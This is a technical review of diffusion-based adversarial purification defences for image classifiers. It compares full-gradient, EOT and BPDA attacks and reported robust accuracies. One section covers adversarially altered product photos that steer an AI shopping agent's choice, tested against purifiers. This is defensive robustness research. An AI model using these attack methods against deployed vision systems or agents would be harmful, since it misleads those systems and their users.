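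A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. To train one, engineers add Gaussian noise to clean images in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo the steps one at a time. The trained model normally creates a new picture from pure noise, but DiffPure starts from a partly noised copy of its input, so the output keeps the input's main content. The model learns only from clean images, so the defender needs no adversarial images for training and can leave the classifier unchanged.

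### Adding noise and removing it

Let t measure the progress of the noising, from 0 for the original image to 1 for pure noise. DiffPure picks a stopping point t* and computes

x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n

Here x′ is the attacked image, n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. The diffusion model then works back to t = 0. In the common version with discrete steps, each step computes

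xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − bₜ · N(xₜ, t)) / aₜ + sₜ · z

N is the network's estimate of the noise in xₜ, z is fresh random noise, and aₜ, bₜ and sₜ are constants that follow from the noise schedule.

*LightPure* (2024) puts the necessary noise at 7.5% to 15% of the full schedule, depending on the dataset. With the usual schedule, 10% is like adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to pixel values between 0 and 1. That is about 43/255, more than five times the common attack budget of 8/255.

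Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. They also prove that the distance between DiffPure's output and the clean original is at most the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is smallest at t* = 0, when DiffPure does nothing. It helps to explain why too much noise does harm, but it can't show that the output is closer to the original than the attacked image was.

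Even after DiffPure adds noise, an attacked image can remain far from the clean one. An attack that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17 in any one direction, so the noised attacked image is still about ten standard deviations from the noised clean one, and the noise doesn't erase the attack. DiffPure can still remove an oblivious attack because a denoiser trained on clean images tends to discard patterns that those images lack, but an informed attacker looks for a perturbation that the denoiser keeps.

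### Why the gradient is expensive and noisy

That search needs a gradient through the whole purification. Standard software stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this growth with the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation and uses constant memory. They presented this as a way to test DiffPure against strong adaptive attacks.

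Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, object that the adjoint method gives only approximate gradients. Their attack saves only the image and the random noise from each step and recomputes the rest when the gradient calculation reaches that step. This keeps memory use constant but roughly doubles the computing time. In their comparison on another iterative purifier, standard software ran out of graphics memory beyond 150 steps.

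DiffPure also draws new noise on every run, so Du and colleagues used EOT, averaging the gradient over 20 runs at each of 100 attack steps. That makes 2,000 complete purifications per image, each with a backward pass. They report that an attack can take several days.

### From 71% to 42%

Attacks with better gradients considerably lowered DiffPure's measured accuracy. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked it with PGD and EOT, using a purification with fewer steps to compute the gradient. *ADBM* (2024) describes a later test that used the full gradient on 512 images. All results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

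| Test of DiffPure | Source of the gradient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purification | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | Full gradient | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| Du and colleagues | Full gradient, step by step | 93.3% | 41.8% |

The last two tests gave nearly the same result with different classifiers, so DiffPure's accuracy under this kind of attack is probably about 42%. The measured accuracy depends heavily on how the attack approximates the gradient. When Du and colleagues used BPDA's cruder substitute, DiffPure kept 86.1%.

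On ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 40.9% with a ResNet-50 and 44.4% with a wider ResNet. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34%, but on only 100 photographs, so the standard errors are 4 to 5 points.

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still reports much higher figures. In its tests, DiffPure kept 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The classifier was different, CLIP, so the result isn't directly comparable. But DiffPure's clean accuracy was 86.5%, so the attack lowered accuracy by only about one point, as one would expect if it had no useful gradient. The paper's own purifier, which concentrates the noise in the frequencies where attacks are strongest, scored 92.2% in the same test, and that figure needs the same caution.

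### How much of the robustness is randomness?

Random noise can lead a tester to overestimate or underestimate a purifier's robustness. Suppose a purified image gets the wrong label on 5% of runs. A tester who tries 20 such images and stops at the first mistake will record a successful attack 64% of the time, even though each image is usually labelled correctly. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, reportedly cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues purified each of DiffAttack's images 50 times and averaged the classifier's scores, accuracy was 61.6%.

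Accuracy measured with a single purification per image is also unreliable. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and measured accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image. With 50 purifications per image, accuracy ranged only from 55.0% to 58.3%.

Yiming Liu and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who knows which random numbers the purifier will draw. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A diffusion purifier with random denoising steps kept 16.8% accuracy, and one that adds noise only at the start kept 5.0%. More than half of DiffPure's 42% therefore seems to depend on the attacker being unable to predict the noise. This attacker is less realistic than one who knows only the weights, because a defender can draw fresh noise for every image. But the result suggests that the denoising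 itself offers little protection against an attack computed for it.

Randomness also failed to protect another purifier, which moves an image in 1,500 small random steps towards images with higher probability under an energy-based model. Its designers had reported 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT. Du and colleagues reduced this to 6.1% by using the full gradient. They had to retrain the model with a smoother activation function to get a usable gradient, but the retrained version still scored 49.8% under BPDA, so the change explains little of the drop.

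### Learning the map from attacked to clean images again

DiffPure needs a lot of noise to remove an attack, but noise also destroys detail. *ADBM* reports that running the noising process longer steadily raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. Several newer designs therefore go back to training on attacked images and their clean originals.

*ADBM* trains a purifier to map a noised attacked image to the clean original. The purifier still adds noise, but its training accounts for the perturbation that remains. *FlowPure*, from 2025, trains a network to move an image gradually along a path from its attacked version to the clean one. A second version of FlowPure uses Gaussian noise instead of attacks, for defenders who don't know which attack to expect.

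Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, a different team from MANI-Pure's, start from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works on a compressed code z instead of pixels. During training they attack the code and construct

z̃ₜ = √ᾱₜ · z + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n + cₜ · δ

Here δ is the attack's change to the code, and cₜ falls to zero as t does. Each training path therefore starts with the attack present and ends without it. The network learns to jump from any point on this path to the clean code, so DBLP needs far fewer steps than DiffPure. It purifies an ImageNet photograph in about 0.2 seconds, while DiffPure takes about 53. DBLP also receives a map of the edges in the attacked image, which helps it preserve detail.

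Huang and colleagues compare these purifiers with adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. The first row below shows the classifier in their table that did best under L-infinity attacks, which it was trained to resist.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
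| DBLP | 94.8% | 58.4% | 64.4% | 59.4% |

Adversarial training did much better than the diffusion purifiers on the attack used in training, but much worse on the other two. The purifiers' results vary much less with the type of attack, which is the best argument for them. ADBM beat DiffPure by 5.5 points under the L-infinity attack, in a test run by ADBM's own designers.

DBLP's scores are harder to interpret. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it kept 75.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 and 74.2% under 200 steps at 8/255. Doubling the budget should have helped an informed attacker more than that. Huang and colleagues give the attack's budget and number of steps but don't say whether its gradient passed through DBLP. They also tried Diff-PGD, which takes its gradient through a diffusion model. Ten steps of it at 8/255 cut accuracy to 63.0%, well below the result for 200 steps of PGD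 at the same budget. This suggests that the PGD attacks were computed without the purifier.

Diff-PGD isn't a demanding test either. DiffPure kept 53.8% accuracy under it at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but only 22% under Du and colleagues' full-gradient attack at half that budget. DBLP's accuracy under the full-gradient attack is unknown.

### A purifier without randomness

PurSAMERE avoids the problems of random testing by giving the same output every time. It searches near the input for an image that a denoiser reproduces well. For a candidate x, it adds noise, denoises the result and measures the distance back to x:

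R(x) = (1/σ²) · E‖x − D(x + σn)‖²

D is a denoiser that learned from clean images, and σ sets the amount of noise. Hoang and colleagues show that, for small σ, a low R favours images near a local peak in the distribution of clean images. At each step, the search evaluates the gradient at a slightly worse nearby point, which steers it away from narrow dips caused only by errors in the denoiser. The search uses the same noise samples every time, so the attacker can know them too. Hoang and colleagues also retrain the classifier on a mixture of original and purified images.

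On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PurSAMERE was 67.9% accurate under 200 steps of BPDA and 84.6% accurate on clean images. Hoang and colleagues compare the first figure with 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM. They label both of these as BPDA results, but the figures come from *ADBM*, which describes a full-gradient attack. Du and colleagues measured 86.1% for DiffPure under BPDA, so a comparison using the same kind of gradient would probably favour DiffPure.

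Hoang and colleagues tested PurSAMERE with BPDA because clipping and repeated optimisation make its search hard to differentiate. The energy-based purifier also moved images step by step towards likelier ones, and its accuracy fell from about 50% under BPDA to 6% under a full-gradient attack. PurSAMERE may do better, but Hoang and colleagues didn't test it that way.

### Does realism make a purifier harder to attack?

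Training with a discriminator pushes a purifier's outputs to look like clean images, and diffusion models are also good at producing such images. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this realism itself makes attacks harder, using image codecs as purifiers. A codec compresses and reconstructs a picture, which discards some of the detail and perhaps some of the attack.

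One of the codecs Räber and colleagues tested, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. At the high setting, it fills in plausible texture where compression has removed the original. They attacked the codec and an ImageNet classifier together, using 5,000 photographs. Clean accuracy was 46.1% with low realism and 62.0% with high realism.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
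|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Better clean accuracy accounts for only part of the advantage. After 400 steps at 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism version kept 17%.

Misleading gradients could have produced the same pattern, as they did with another codec, Hyperprior, which kept about 79% accuracy under 400 steps of PGD at 8/255. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, the result hardly changed, so the real gradient had been useless to the attacker. They then trained a U-net to imitate the codec and used the U-net's gradient instead, and accuracy fell to 1.0% at 4/255. With CRDR at high realism, however, this substitute did less damage at 4/255 than the real gradient. The loss also varied about as smoothly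 at high realism as at low, although in both cases it was much rougher than the loss of the classifier alone.

Realism therefore seems to help, at least for these codecs, but it doesn't make them robust, since accuracy was only 6.5% at the common budget of 8/255. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

Their small test of Lee and Kim's own diffusion purifier, which adds noise gradually over several rounds, left about 20% accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255. That purifier took more than an hour to process 100 images, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds.

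### Transfer between purifiers, and a test on web pages

Keeping a purifier secret may offer little protection if a similar one is public. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that attacks on one purifier often work on others. When the classifier stayed the same, the transferred attacks had an average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255.

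Purifiers can also protect systems that do more than label a photograph. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from AToP's, tested them on an AI agent that looks at a rendered shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product so that the agent chooses it. The attack budget was 64/255, which made the changes visible but left the products recognisable to people. Their "grey-box" attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence, so this report calls him oblivious.

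The main purifier in the test, DC-4, is a diffusion purifier that adds more noise to the parts of the page it estimates to be important. Lin and colleagues compared it with JPEG compression and with random noise alone, at settings that lowered clean accuracy about as much as DC-4 did. The table gives the share of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

| Defence | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
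|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the important parts | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The adaptive attack removed most of the protection that JPEG and random noise provided, while the diffusion purifiers kept more of theirs. Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' adaptive figures as upper bounds. The attack ran for 60 steps and averaged over only two noise draws per step, compared with the 20 that Du and colleagues used. DC-4's 57.5% is also imprecise, since it comes from 60 pages and has a 95% interval of 45% to 70%.

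Choosing where to add noise made no measurable difference. Under the oblivious attack, DC-4 scored 87.5% with its map of important regions and 84.2% without it, a difference within the margin of error. The amount of noise mattered much more. With a single noise level for the whole page, accuracy rose from 33.3% at about 5% of the schedule to 75.0% at 17.5%.

Classifier tests also miss a practical problem with diffusion purifiers, which usually shrink their input to a fixed size, such as 256 × 256 pixels. When Lin and colleagues purified photographs this way and had the agent read text from them, its accuracy on clean images fell by 35.7 points. Purifying the photographs in overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

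### A purifier with a proof

A better attack could still lower all these figures. Salman and colleagues' denoised smoothing, by contrast, comes with a guarantee that no attack can break. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. The denoiser is trained on clean images with the same amount of added noise.

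Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had proved the underlying result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Let p be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. No change with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the most probable label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It gives the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the distribution lies.

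With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between the two labels is a flat surface at right angles to the attack. An attack of length r then lowers the winning label's probability from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

An attack of length 0.3 lowers p, the probability that a noised image is classified correctly, from 0.90 to about 0.75, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 0.5. No decision boundary allows a larger drop, so the proof holds for any denoiser and classifier, even if the attacker knows all their weights. The denoiser is meant to raise p, because an ordinary classifier often mislabels heavily noised images.

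Better denoisers and classifiers have raised the guaranteed accuracy. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues' method guaranteed the correct label for 33% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, using a ResNet-50. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% by combining an existing diffusion model with a stronger existing classifier, without further training. They ran the diffusion model for only one step per noisy copy. At larger radii, their guaranteed accuracy was 54% (radius 1) and 13% (radius 3). Chaowei Xiao and colleagues ran the full denoising process several times for each noisy copy and voted over the results. *DensePure* (2022) reports that this improved accuracy on ImageNet by 7% on average, but it required much more computation.

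The guarantee also requires many copies, because the defender can only estimate p by counting votes. Suppose every copy gets the same label, and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. More noise would allow a larger radius but make the copies harder to label.

These radii are small compared with the usual L-infinity budgets. An attack at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of 1.74. Guaranteeing a prediction against it with σ = 0.5 would require all but about ten of 100,000 noisy copies to receive the same label. At DiffPure's noise level of about 0.17, no practical number of copies would be enough. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attack at 4/255 can have an L2 length of 6.1, about twice the radius at which Carlini and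 colleagues could guarantee 13% accuracy.
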